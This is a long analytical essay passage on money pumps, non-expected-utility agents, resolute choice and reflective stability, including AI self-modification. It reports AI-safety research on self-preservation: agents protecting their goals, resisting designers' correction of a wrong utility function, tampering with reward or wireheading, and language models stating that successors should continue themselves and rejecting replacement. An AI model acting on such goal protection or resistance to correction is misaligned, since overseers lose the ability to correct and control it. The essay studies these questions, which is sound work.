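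The table shows the results of this pump and a second one, in which an agent without feelings trades on the outcome of two coin tosses.

| Pump and measure | Without trading | After both trades |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed gamble, money | 24 or 0 | 17.1 or −6.9 |
| Delayed gamble, money minus anxiety | 16.8 or −7.2 | 17.1 or −6.9 |
| Two coins, money | 20 or 10 | 19.75 or 8.85 |

However the coin lands, the agent in the delayed gamble loses 6.9 in money but gains 0.3 by its own measure, because it had a calm day instead of an anxious one. If the trader charges the highest prices the agent will accept, the agent ends up with 4.8 on average, the same as without trading. The trader can therefore take the whole value of the calm day, but no more.

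The same limit holds if the agent suspects that the trader might offer the release. When it buys the promise, it averages over two outcomes, the sure 10 and the toss minus the second fee. It will pay the second fee only if the toss is still at least as good as the 10, so the release leaves it at least as well off as it had expected. The suspicion makes the promise harder to sell because it brings back some of the anxiety. At these prices, the agent refuses the promise if it thinks the release is more than about 3 per cent likely.

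Some of an anxious agent's payments are not purchases in this sense. The naive agent paid 1 to raise a sure payment that it never took. It would have been calm without paying, so the fee was a sure loss even by its own measure.

### Selling a plan and its reversal

The second pump uses the agent from the earlier two-coin example, which has no feelings but penalises variance. It holds a prospect that pays 20 if a coin lands tails and 10 if it lands heads, which scores 13.75. Before the toss, the trader offers to replace the 10 with a second toss that pays 24 or 4. That plan scores 14.05, so the agent would pay up to 0.30 for the change; suppose it pays 0.25. If the coin lands heads, the second toss scores only 9 on its own, so the agent would pay up to 1 to get the sure 10 back; suppose it pays 0.9.

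The agent now has its original prospect with less money in both branches. If the coin lands tails, the agent has paid 0.25 for a second toss that never took place. If the coin lands heads, the agent has paid 1.15 to end up with the 10 it started with. The payments didn't spare the agent any anxiety, because it doesn't experience anxiety. Even by the agent's own formula, the resulting prospect scores only about 12.8.

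One could reply that the agent got what it wanted, because it briefly held a plan with a better score. If so, the agent values the state of holding a good plan, as it might value calm, and a modeller should include that state in the outcome. But if the score serves only to choose between prospects, a better score has no value in itself, and the agent wastes money by paying for an improvement that it then undoes.

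Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Allais Paradox* describes a pump with the same structure. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12.05, a switch determines the prize. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B pays $27,000 unless a 34-sided die shows 34. A person who makes Allais's choices prefers B before noon and A afterwards, so they will pay a penny to move the switch to B and, if the game continues, another penny to move it back to A.

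### The risk the agent already holds

The second pump works only because the agent already holds a risky prospect. Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, considers an outsider who knows an agent's preferences, can split any lottery into stages, and can offer a swap at each stage. He proves that whenever an agent violates independence, there is some risky starting position from which the outsider can take money without ever paying any out. The outsider must be able to see how the agent's initial risk turns out, as the trader with the two coins can.

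Green finds that if the agent starts with a sure amount of money, the outsider can money-pump it only if it violates independence in certain ways. The agent is safe if its preferences are *quasi-convex*, meaning it never ranks a mixture of two lotteries above both. Agents that dislike variance or entropy meet this condition, because mixing adds uncertainty.

A trader may profit on average from the variance-minding agent, but can't be certain of a profit. The agent accepts no trade that lowers its score. On average, a coin landing leaves the mean unchanged and lowers the variance, so on at least one branch the agent's score is no lower than before. If every coin lands on such a branch, the agent ends with at least as large a sum as it began with.

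An agent that likes uncertainty can be money-pumped if it ignores its past gambles. The mother in Machina's example would rather toss a coin than give a treat to either child outright. If she ignored the earlier tosses, she would want to toss again after each result. Suppose she has decided to give the treat to Abigail, and a trader owns the only coin. The trader could charge her for toss after toss, and she would still end up giving the treat to one of the children.

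Green concludes that the case for quasi-convexity is strong, but that the result is only a "qualified bolstering" of the case for independence, since the starting positions from which an agent can be exploited may never arise. This is more reassuring for an agent with money in a bank account than for an investor, whose wealth is already a lottery with public results.

### Whether anything can count as a purchase

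If paying for a calm day counts as a purchase rather than a loss, the professor might say the same about paying for the swaps. Perhaps each swap brought $20 worth of pleasure at having a new contract. A commenter in the online discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* points out that an agent buying benefits that an observer can't see could behave exactly like one being money-pumped.

An observer can distinguish the two by varying the trades. The agent in the delayed gamble buys the promise to avoid a day of anxiety, so it will pay nothing for the promise if the choice follows immediately. Its payments for both trades also never total more than 7.2, the anxiety it avoids. The professor's preferences imply neither limit. Gustafsson describes a version of the pump in which an agent with cyclic preferences pays over $1,000,000 for something it could have kept for free, as long as a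 small gain in money on each option doesn't change its preferences.

Gustafsson limits how finely outcomes can be described. Under his rule, which is close to Broome's, two outcomes count as different exactly when rationality does not require indifference between them. A calm day therefore counts as different from an anxious one, but "the original contract" does not count as different from "the original contract when I could have had it for free". By the time the professor can make that comparison, the lost money is a sunk cost, and Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about a sunk cost for its own sake.

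Regret is harder to classify than anxiety because it depends on comparing what the agent receives with what it would have received from the options it rejected. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) includes both in its description of an outcome. A utility function over such outcomes that includes this comparison can produce Allais's choices without violating independence. In the paper's version of the problem, a weight of 0.003 on the comparison is enough.

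That may excuse the choices, but not both payments in Yudkowsky's pump. The second penny could buy protection from regret, since a person who kept the switch at B and won nothing would know that they could have had $24,000. But the first penny buys a setting that the person never uses. If they had left the switch at A throughout, they would have had the same prize, the same alternatives to regret, and two more pennies. In the delayed gamble, by contrast, the first payment buys the calm and the second buys the better gamble.

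### Foresight and a harder pump

So far the agents have not looked ahead to later offers. An agent that does look ahead can use backward induction, in which it works out what it would choose last and treats that choice as settled when making the earlier ones. The professor would see that accepting every swap leads back to the start, and would stop after the first swap with the assistant professorship.

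Foresight also protects the agent from the trader with the two coins. The agent sees that if it buys the second toss, it will pay to get rid of it after heads. The first trade therefore leads to a prospect that scores 12.8 rather than 14.05, so the agent declines it and keeps the 13.75 it has.

In the delayed gamble, foresight prevents the money pump but makes the agent worse off. An agent that knows it will buy its release gets no calm from the promise, so it refuses the first trade and has an anxious day, worth a total of 4.8. The agent that didn't foresee the second offer got 5.1. To get the calm, the agent with foresight needs a promise that nobody can cancel.

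But a trader can adapt to an agent's foresight. *Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump that backward induction does not stop, because the trader keeps making the offers. Gustafsson prefers a pump in which the agent pays at its first choice and the game then ends. This avoids the awkward assumption that an agent would still trust its own rationality after acting irrationally.

His pump against violations of independence works on the agent with the two coins. Suppose the agent starts with the prospect it likes best, which pays 20 on tails and the second toss for 24 or 4 on heads. The trader offers to go away now for 0.2, and says that if it stays, it will offer the sure 10 after heads in exchange for the second toss, at no charge. The agent knows that it would accept the 10. It pays the trader to leave, because doing so scores 13.85, while letting the trader stay leads to the plan that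 scores 13.75. It ends up with 19.8, 23.8 or 3.8, when it could have had 20, 24 or 4 by turning down both offers.

The agent could avoid a sure loss by refusing to pay, but it would then be left with a prospect it likes less. This is the same failure as paying to be bound to a plan that the agent could have carried out without being bound.

A similar trader can take money from the anxious agent. Suppose this agent holds a sure 10 and faces no gamble. At the start of date 1, the trader announces that tomorrow it will offer the toss for 24 or nothing in exchange for the 10, unless the agent pays 5 today. The agent knows it would accept tomorrow, so waiting for the offer is worth 4.8 to it. Paying leaves it with a calm day and a sure 5, so it pays the trader not to make an offer it would accept.

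Avoiding anxiety doesn't justify the payment when the agent is compared with one that would refuse the toss and knows it, because that agent has an equally calm day and keeps the 10. The payment is reasonable only if we hold the agent's forecast fixed. An agent that expected to accept the toss and then refused it would have the 10 after an anxious day, which is worth 2.8 and so is worse than the 5. The trader profits because the agent correctly predicts that it would accept the toss.

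### Resolute agents

Neither of these traders can exploit a resolute agent. In the two-coin example, it refuses to pay, refuses the sure 10 after heads, and keeps the plan that scored 14.05. The anxious agent also refuses both offers if its forecast depends on how it will actually choose. It then has nothing to worry about at date 1 and keeps the whole 10.

Gustafsson considers six accounts of resoluteness and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. If the agent with the two coins chooses the second toss after heads while still preferring the 10, it acts against a preference that is supposed to include everything it cares about. If it changes its preferences to suit the plan, it escapes the pump, but the need to change them suggests that something was wrong with the old ones. If making a plan removes the ability to depart from it, the agent has an option to bind itself that the original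 problem did not contain, and the trader can set a problem in which using that option is too expensive.

An agent might instead care about keeping to its plan, and count doing so as part of the outcome. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it no longer apply.

These objections are strong against the agent with the two coins if all it wants is money. Machina's reply would let the agent keep both its plan and its preferences, but only if it still cares, after heads, about the 20 it missed. Gustafsson assumes that it shouldn't, because his argument relies on a form of tree consequentialism he calls *decision-tree separability*. Anyone who accepts Machina's view of past risk will reject that premise, so the money pump doesn't settle the disagreement between Hammond and Machina.

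The anxious agent has a better reason to be resolute, because its calm day depends on being the kind of agent that will refuse. Gustafsson would reply that this reason no longer applies by the time the agent has to refuse, which is the same dispute as in the toxin puzzle.

### Whether money pumps force expected utility

Many writers conclude from money pumps that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. In the version of the argument that *On The Independence Axiom* presents in order to question it, the reason is that anyone who violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is open to exploitation.

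In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows that agents that violate the axioms of expected utility theory can be money-pumped, although writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems" as if one did. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms. It isn't about trades or losses, so it can't show that an agent that violates the axioms will lose anything. Thornley's main example is completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. An agent that can't rank two jobs can avoid being pumped by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Without that rule, it could swap the first job for the second and then the second for a slightly worse version of the first.

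A defender of the theorems can reply that this rule makes the agent's choice depend on options it no longer has. Gustafsson makes this point about agents that stick to a plan whenever they don't prefer to depart from it. When the agent reaches the last swap, the better version of the first job is no longer available, and it isn't clear why taking the worse version would then be irrational. As with independence, the two sides agree that the agent can avoid the loss but disagree about separability.

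Another reply is to prove a theorem that does mention losses. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* derives a version of expected utility from the assumption that no bookmaker can lead the agent into a result it is bound to regret. The proof needs several assumptions about money, including that the agent values each contract independently of any others it holds. The variance-minding agent violates that assumption. To this agent, a contract that pays 10 if a coin lands heads is worth 3.75 on its own, but 6.25 if the agent already holds one that pays 10 on tails, because the two together guarantee 10. Someone who thinks this kind of hedging is reasonable will reject the assumption, so the proof gives them no reason to accept its conclusion.

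The same proof also shows that the result can depend on how loss is measured. Its definition of regret compares what the agent holds after some uncertainty has resolved with what it would have held had it not traded. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the variance-minding agent gets a sure 3.75 or a second coin toss for 10 or nothing. The agent values each of these at 3.75 but the whole gamble at only 3.73, so before the first toss it would pay 0.01 to swap the gamble for a sure 3.75. However the first coin lands, the agent then holds 3.74 and would otherwise have held something it values at 3.75, so by this definition it is bound to regret the trade. But it is not certain to lose money, since the second toss might have paid nothing. The trade is therefore a money pump only if loss is measured by the agent's own valuations between the two tosses.

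Avoiding money pumps is not enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximiser. The most general argument for this is in Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001). Within a formal framework for money-pump arguments, they show that behaviour can be invulnerable to pumps while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions, even if it also meets a requirement they call maximal opportunism. To derive a ranking of options that obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, they have to add two further conditions to maximal opportunism.

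An agent can also depart from expected utility in some ways and keep separability, if it is careful about where it departs. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) studies models that an agent applies backwards through a given tree, one stage at a time. An agent that judges options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities can do this consistently if it builds the set for the whole tree by multiplying the probabilities at the separate stages. In two other well-known families of models, the agent can depart from expected utility in at most one stage.

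The agent with the two coins could do something similar by penalising only the variance of the second toss and taking a plain average over the first. Before the first toss, taking the 10 on heads would then be worth 15 and gambling would be worth 14.5. The agent would still prefer the 10 after the toss, so the trader would have no reversal to exploit. However, the agent would no longer mind the gap between 20 and 10, which was part of the uncertainty it disliked.

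Maximising expected utility does not protect every agent either. Green proves that no outsider can lead an expected-utility maximiser into a position plainly worse than its original one, but his agents care only about the money they receive. The anxious agent maximises expected utility over extended outcomes and still pays 5 to a trader who merely announces an offer. Its outcomes depend on what it expects to do, so the trader can affect them without completing any trade at date 2.

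Machina's agent, which counts the risks it has already borne, avoids the pumps by giving up separability, but it may not remain very different from an expected-utility maximiser. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, show that if such an agent's preferences are smooth enough to be differentiable, they come arbitrarily close to expected utility after an event of low probability. Suppose the variance-minding agent was almost certain to win 20 and missed it. Machina's rule then has it rank its remaining options almost exactly by the expected value of

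$$(x-20) - 0.05\,(x-20)^2,$$

where $x$ is the money it receives. This is an ordinary curved utility function, with 20 as a point of comparison. The penalty for variance is still present in the original formula, but the branch that the agent has reached was too unlikely for the nonlinear part to matter much.

Anyone's life so far is a very unlikely series of events, so an agent that counted all its past risks in this way would by now make choices that are hard to distinguish from expected-utility maximisation. However, *Dynamic consistency and reference points* (Segal, 1997) shows that preferences can be dynamically consistent, and treat a multi-stage lottery like the equivalent single-stage one, without converging to expected utility. After each event, one set of equally good lotteries must still have the straight-line form that all such sets have under expected utility, but the other sets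 can take any shape. Segal connects this to reference points, the levels from which people measure gains and losses.

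## Reflective stability and the choice of a successor

An agent that foresees its own change of mind can arrange the later choice itself if it can edit its own program or build another agent to act in its place. It then does not have to buy a promise from someone else. Its *successor* is whichever agent then acts, whether a rewritten version of the old agent or a new one.

An agent is *reflectively consistent* with respect to a feature if it approves of a successor that shares the feature, and *reflectively stable* if it approves only of successors that share it. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, illustrates the difference with a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose each paperclip is worth 1 to the agent and the threshold is 9. As Armstrong points out in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the agent will be content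 once it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten paperclips. It would approve of a successor with the same threshold, but also of one that makes as many paperclips as possible, because it can expect either to reach 9. Satisficing is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. An agent that maximises the number of paperclips approves only of successors with the same aim, because any other would make fewer.

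Stability is not good in itself, and most people would prefer the paperclip maximiser to be less stable. An agent can also be stable in only some respects. For example, it may want to keep its goals but replace the procedure it uses to pursue them.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

The best-known argument that goals are stable is in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), with a short version in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The argument runs roughly as follows.

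1. A sufficiently capable system can change its own software and hardware, and such a change affects everything it does afterwards.
2. It judges the change by its present goals, as it judges any other action.
3. If the change alters those goals, even slightly, the system may act against its present goals for the rest of its existence.
4. Later versions will modify themselves too, and may lose goals that are buried somewhere in the code. The system therefore has a reason to make its goals explicit.
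5. Other agents can exploit inconsistent preferences, so the system will remove inconsistencies in advance and come to behave as if it maximised a utility function.
6. A successor maximises whatever utility function it has. The best way to score highly on the present function is therefore to pass it on unchanged.

Nick Bostrom later used the term *goal-content integrity* for an agent's resulting tendency to protect its present goals from change. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and expects that more would die if he took it. According to the article, wanting stable goals requires only that the agent choose by consequences and understand how its code affects the world. Achieving stability also takes skill, since an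 agent that is bad at rewriting itself may damage its goals by accident.

The fifth step is the weakest, because an agent can avoid money pumps without maximising expected utility. But the conclusion about goals can hold without that step. Gandhi can refuse the pill without having a utility function, as long as he judges the future by what he wants now. The second step is a bigger problem for an agent whose preferences change over time, because its "present goals" on Monday may conflict with those on Tuesday.

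Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because a utility function has to be stored in the physical world. An agent could have a goal about the stored function itself, such as wanting it to be zero. It could delete parts of the function that it never expects to use, if storing them takes too many resources. It could also add a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it and show the new function to a potential attacker as a deterrent, a case Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds cases in which an agent is under pressure. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones if the alternative is destruction. In these cases, too, the agent uses its present goals to decide whether to accept the change.

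### Three ways of valuing the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into a theorem and shows where it fails. At each step, the agent in the paper's model chooses an action and receives an observation. In one version of the model, the agent also chooses its policy for the next step, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. In the other, it also chooses its next utility function, which then determines its policy.

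Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent receives 0.6 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops trying, and discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9. In the table, $u$ is the current utility function, $u'$ the next one, $h$ the history including the latest observation, and $\gamma$ the discount factor of 0.9. $V_u^{\pi}$ is the value, measured by $u$, of following policy $\pi$ from then on, and $\pi'$ is the policy the agent follows after the change.

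| Agent | Value of an action | Keeping the goal | Entering the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $\mathbb{E}[u'(h)+\gamma V_{u'}(h)]$ | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | $\mathbb{E}[u(h)+\gamma V_u^{\pi}(h)]$ | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | $\mathbb{E}[u(h)+\gamma V_u^{\pi'}(h)]$ | 6 | 1.5 |

The *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for such an agent to replace its utility function with one that gives everything the highest possible score. The agent then has no reason to play chess well, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving high scores.

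The *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. It therefore sees no difference between entering the command and not entering it, and may damage itself by accident.

The *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but it foresees that it would play badly after the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its initial policy is optimal by this measure, every policy it later adopts will choose actions just as good by the original utility function. The theorem assumes that the agent's utility and beliefs don't depend on which modifications it has made.

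Suppose the agent is about to install a policy that would act badly after some observation, as judged by the original function. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so installing that policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original one. An optimal agent therefore won't install it, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true of the ignorant agent. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

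"Safe" here has a narrow meaning. A realistic agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, which is harmless. It may also tamper with the chess program to receive rewards without winning, because this doesn't change its utility function. And if its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake.

### A successor for the delayed gamble

Everitt and colleagues' agent adds up the same discounted utilities at every date, so a successor with the same utility function will want to carry out the original plan. The agent in the delayed gamble has no such guarantee. If it builds a successor with the same preferences and way of choosing, that successor will toss the coin at date 2, and the agent values its prospects today at 4.8. If it builds a successor bound to take the sure 10, it values them at 10.

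A naive agent resembles the ignorant agent in the table. It assumes that its present policy will determine tomorrow's choice, so it sees nothing to fix. A sophisticated agent resembles the realistic one, because it predicts what its successor will do and evaluates the result by its own current standards. This foresight prevents the agent in the chess example from modifying itself, but here it gives the agent a reason to do so, and the modification is worth 5.2.

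The agent can make this change while keeping its weight of 0.05 on variance. It could write a small penalty for tossing into its successor's utility function, instead of having someone else impose one. This works like Shulman's threat of retaliation, but it influences the agent's own forecast instead of an enemy. If similar gambles arrived every week, the agent could write a general rule that compares whole policies instead of single acts. It would gain 5.2 a week and mind uncertainty as much as before.

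So the agent is not reflectively consistent about its decision rule, because it disapproves of a successor that uses the same rule. It can still approve of a successor that shares its dislike of uncertainty. Dynamic inconsistency gives the agent a motive to change its decision rule, but this is not in itself a motive to stop disliking uncertainty.

Some decision rules give an agent no such motive. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. They study *updateless decision theory*, proposed by Wei Dai, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it would face. In their main example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.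 Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. After heads, an updateless agent still pays, even though it only loses $10 by doing so.

Demski and colleagues prove that if utility depends only on outward behaviour, an agent that chooses its whole policy in this way never strictly prefers to modify itself. For every policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one, and so has the same utility. They call the condition on utility *fairness*, because an environment that rewarded agents for their internal workings could give an agent a reason to abandon any decision rule.

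In the delayed gamble, fairness holds if the agent's forecast follows what it will do. An updateless agent then takes the 10, has a calm day, and gains nothing from a lock on its later choice. But suppose the agent would take the 10 without a lock, yet can feel calm only when it sees one in place. Two policies with the same outward behaviour then produce different amounts of anxiety, so the agent has a reason to modify itself.

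Choosing a complete policy in advance is also unrealistic for a powerful agent, because it must work out much of what to do as situations arise. Demski and colleagues therefore prove a similar theorem for an agent that chooses one action at a time and cannot predict its later actions. They have to assume the agent can judge how good its later choice will be without knowing what that choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding it. They present all these results as mathematical sketches.

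### Which stable agent an unstable one would become

Armstrong thinks that anyone who shows a set of preferences to be unstable should then ask what stable design the agent would move towards, and whether that design would keep the properties that made the original attractive (*Closest stable alternative preferences*). He expects money pumps to push the agent towards behaving like an expected-utility maximiser, more strongly the more related decisions it faces. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales sets out the related prediction that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility. Agents can also avoid money pumps in other ways, so such behaviour is at most a tendency.

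Armstrong describes two ways an agent without practical limits could respond. An "unlosing" agent remembers its past decisions and follows its existing preferences except when doing so would complete a losing series. Alternatively, an agent could make one "ultra choice" among all possible rules for turning observations into actions, based on the consequences it expects from each.

Both methods protect the agent from the trader with the two coins. After heads, the unlosing agent remembers that it paid 0.25 for the second toss and refuses to pay 0.9 to undo it. An agent that makes an ultra choice has the same plan from the start. The two methods give different results in the delayed gamble. The unlosing agent makes no decision at date 1, so it has no past decision to protect at date 2. It tosses then, after an anxious day. An ultra choice made before the anxiety begins would select the rule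 that takes the 10.

The ultra choice also depends on when the agent makes it. Suppose the agent first gains the power to rewrite itself at date 2, and will face another such gamble a week later. Its anxiety about the current gamble is over, so it would write a program that tosses the coin now and takes the sure payment next week. If it had gained this power two days earlier, it would have written a program that takes the sure payment both times.

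For the agent that scores lotteries by variance, the date can even determine which utility function its successor appears to have. Before the first of the two coins lands, its best plan is to gamble on heads, and that plan has a mean of 17. A successor that simply maximised the expected value of

$$x - 0.05\,(x-17)^2$$

would carry out this plan. After heads, it would value the sure 10 at 7.55 and the toss for 24 or 4 at 8.55. But an agent that first gained the power to modify itself after heads would prefer the sure 10, and the corresponding formula has 10 in place of 17. That successor would value the sure 10 at 10 and the toss at 8.2. The same unstable agent could therefore become either of two stable ones, with different attitudes to the same options.

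Neither successor strictly dislikes uncertainty. The one with 17 in its formula penalises distance from 17, so it takes 2.45 off even a sure 10, which involves no uncertainty. This illustrates Armstrong's warning that an agent that nearly maximises some utility $u$ might turn into a true expected-utility maximiser of something else. The agent could avoid this by keeping its original formula and applying it only to complete plans, but it would then have to remember where each plan began.

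Real agents can't store their whole history or compare every possible rule. Armstrong suggests that what they become will depend on which resource they lack and on how they prefer to simplify themselves, which their ordinary preferences don't determine. For satisficers, he found almost no constraint on the behaviour they could end up with.

### Tests on language models

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, looked for a similar pressure in the now outdated GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They drew six cards at random from the card game *Dominion* and asked the model which card in each pair it would rather have in a given state of the game. They then searched the answers for cycles of preference and asked the model whether to keep or remove each one. Over 50 sets of cards, GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 also chose to remove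 every cycle under all six versions of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not always do so.

The researchers call their results very preliminary. The result is also unsurprising. The cards are only a means of winning, so a cycle is a mistake by the model's own standards. But an agent that dislikes uncertainty for its own sake need not see its preferences as a mistake.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted new versions, tested them in conversations, and could declare itself finished at any point. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o did so in one of nine, and was still making changes after 101 versions in a run that Stroganov extended. Opus rejected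 72 per cent of its drafts, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-4o.

Yet honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and persisted through the longest run. A model can therefore keep rewriting its own prompt without abandoning the values it states there. Stroganov examined only the content of the prompts and did not test how the models behaved under them. The models also could not change their training.

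*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of how an agent chooses its successor. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its preferences. The statements included no wishes or intentions. The models then answered multiple-choice questions about imagined situations. In one, the model had developed a more capable successor and had to decide whom the successor should follow. The original models chose the human operator in 96 per cent of answers. Versions trained to identify with their model family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 per cent of answers.

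Training a model to identify with its preferences also made it 24 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace them. The corresponding increase for models trained to identify with their goal was only 8 points. These are stated choices, since no model in the study controlled a real successor. The results also make it harder to find evidence for Omohundro's argument, in which an agent protects its goals because it wants to achieve them. These models became more protective after learning only a description of what they were.

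## Whether an agent would delete its own anxiety

An agent whose dislike of uncertainty disrupts its plans can repair them by changing how it chooses, but it could also remove the dislike. Goal-content integrity, the tendency of agents to preserve their current goals, suggests that it would not. However, the usual examples, such as Gandhi and the paperclip maximiser, have goals about the world outside their minds. If a goal concerns the agent's own mind, deleting the goal may also remove the mental state it was about.

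Suppose the agent decides at date 0, before any anxiety begins, whether the successor that will face the delayed gamble keeps the uncertainty term. At the start of date 1, someone will offer to bind the successor to taking the sure 10, for a fee of 1. A successor with the term accepts, has a calm day and ends up with 9. Otherwise it would have an anxious day and then toss the coin, an outcome worth 4.8. A successor without the term declines the offer and tosses the coin, which pays 12 on average.

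Whether the agent should prefer the 12 depends on whether it still has to subtract 7.2 for the variance. This can't be determined from the formula, which gives the size of the penalty but not the reason for penalizing uncertainty.

### What the term refers to

The agent may mind uncertainty itself, no matter who has it or whether it bothers them. A successor without the anxiety term would be calm, but at date 1 it would still give even odds to 24 and nothing. The agent values those prospects at 4.8 by its present standard, so it refuses the deletion.

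The agent might instead mind the anxious feeling it has whenever the variance is high. Deleting the term removes that feeling and makes the toss worth the full 12, so the agent deletes the term. Similarly, a person who cures a headache doesn't betray any goal by ceasing to want relief.

A third agent minds only its own uncertainty and does not regard the successor as itself. It therefore avoids the penalty by handing over to any successor, even one that keeps the term and spends the day anxious. It is like someone who hands worrying investments to a trustee and does not care whether the trustee worries about them. This agent also prefers a successor without the term, but only because the anxious one would spend money on the promise and give up the better gamble.

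| What the agent minds | Successor keeps the term, promise on sale | Successor keeps the term, no promise | Successor lacks the term | Human parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, whoever has it | 9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | Removing a fire alarm |
| A felt alarm | 9 | 4.8 | 12 | Curing a headache |
| Only its own uncertainty | 9 | 12 | 12 | Handing investments to a trustee |

The promise matters most to the agent that minds uncertainty itself. Without it, both successors would toss the coin, and this agent would be indifferent between them. It wants to keep the term only because the term will lead the successor to reduce the variance. If it could commit the successor to taking the 10 in advance, it would not need the term. In Yudkowsky's vocabulary, it is reflectively consistent about the term, but in this single gamble it is not quite reflectively stable. Over a long future it could not foresee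 every choice, so it would have a stronger reason to insist on a successor that shares its concern. The agent that minds the feeling is not even reflectively consistent, because it disapproves of a successor that would feel as it does.

The trustee case is more complicated than its row suggests, because the agent disregards the successor's worries but counts the successor's winnings as its own. If it cared only about money it received itself, it would place no value on a replacement's winnings and would refuse to be replaced. The answer also depends on whether the agent regards the edited program as itself. If it does, one of the first two rows applies instead. In Hao and Ho's experiments, a few statements about what "I" refers to were enough to change which successors language models said they would choose, so a designer could easily determine by accident what an agent takes itself to be.

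Real anxiety may also be a mixture. If a share $s$ of the 7.2 is a cost of the feeling, and the rest is a cost of the uncertainty itself, deletion is worth

$$4.8 + 7.2s.$$

This exceeds 9 only if the feeling accounts for more than about 58 per cent of the disutility, so an agent that minds the feeling and the other component equally keeps its anxiety.

### Telling the cases apart

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, discuss the related case of wireheading, in which an agent manipulates the internal register that measures its success instead of succeeding. An agent that judged this change by its old goal would not make it. They conclude that a wireheading agent was trying to raise the number in the register all along, and that observers had mistaken its goal.

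If we conclude from the deletion alone that an agent that deletes its anxiety must have minded only the feeling, then no deletion could ever count against goal-content integrity. A theorist who splits outcomes after seeing the choices faces the same problem. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein making a similar point about appetite. If someone wants an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away their appetite, it does not follow that they wanted the punch.

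An observer can avoid the problem by asking two questions before offering the deletion. The first is how much the agent would pay at date 0 to bind a calm successor, one without the term, to the sure 10. An agent that minds uncertainty itself would pay up to 5.2, because binding raises the value of that successor from 4.8 to 10. The other two agents would pay nothing, because they prefer a calm successor to toss. The second question is how much the agent would pay to bind an anxious successor that could not otherwise bind itself. The agent that minds the feeling would pay up to 5.2, but the agent that minds only its own uncertainty would still pay nothing.

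Ordinary desires differ in the same way. In an example that Shaw discusses, Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and goes to bed without eating. It seems wrong to say that his desire was frustrated. Parfit called such desires conditional on their own persistence, and Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley say that a desire like Tom's is "cancelled", neither satisfied nor frustrated. Shaw thinks this third category is unnecessary because "satisfied" has more than one meaning. It can mean that what was desired comes true, or that the desire ends in its normal way, as hunger ends with a meal. A pill that erases hunger does not satisfy it in the second sense.

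Deleting the anxiety is like taking the pill, because it removes the desire to know the result of the toss without satisfying it. Learning the result is like having the meal. Whether the agent would choose deletion depends on whether it would leave anything for the agent to object to. If the agent's dislike of not knowing was conditional on its own persistence, only the money is left to consider after the deletion.

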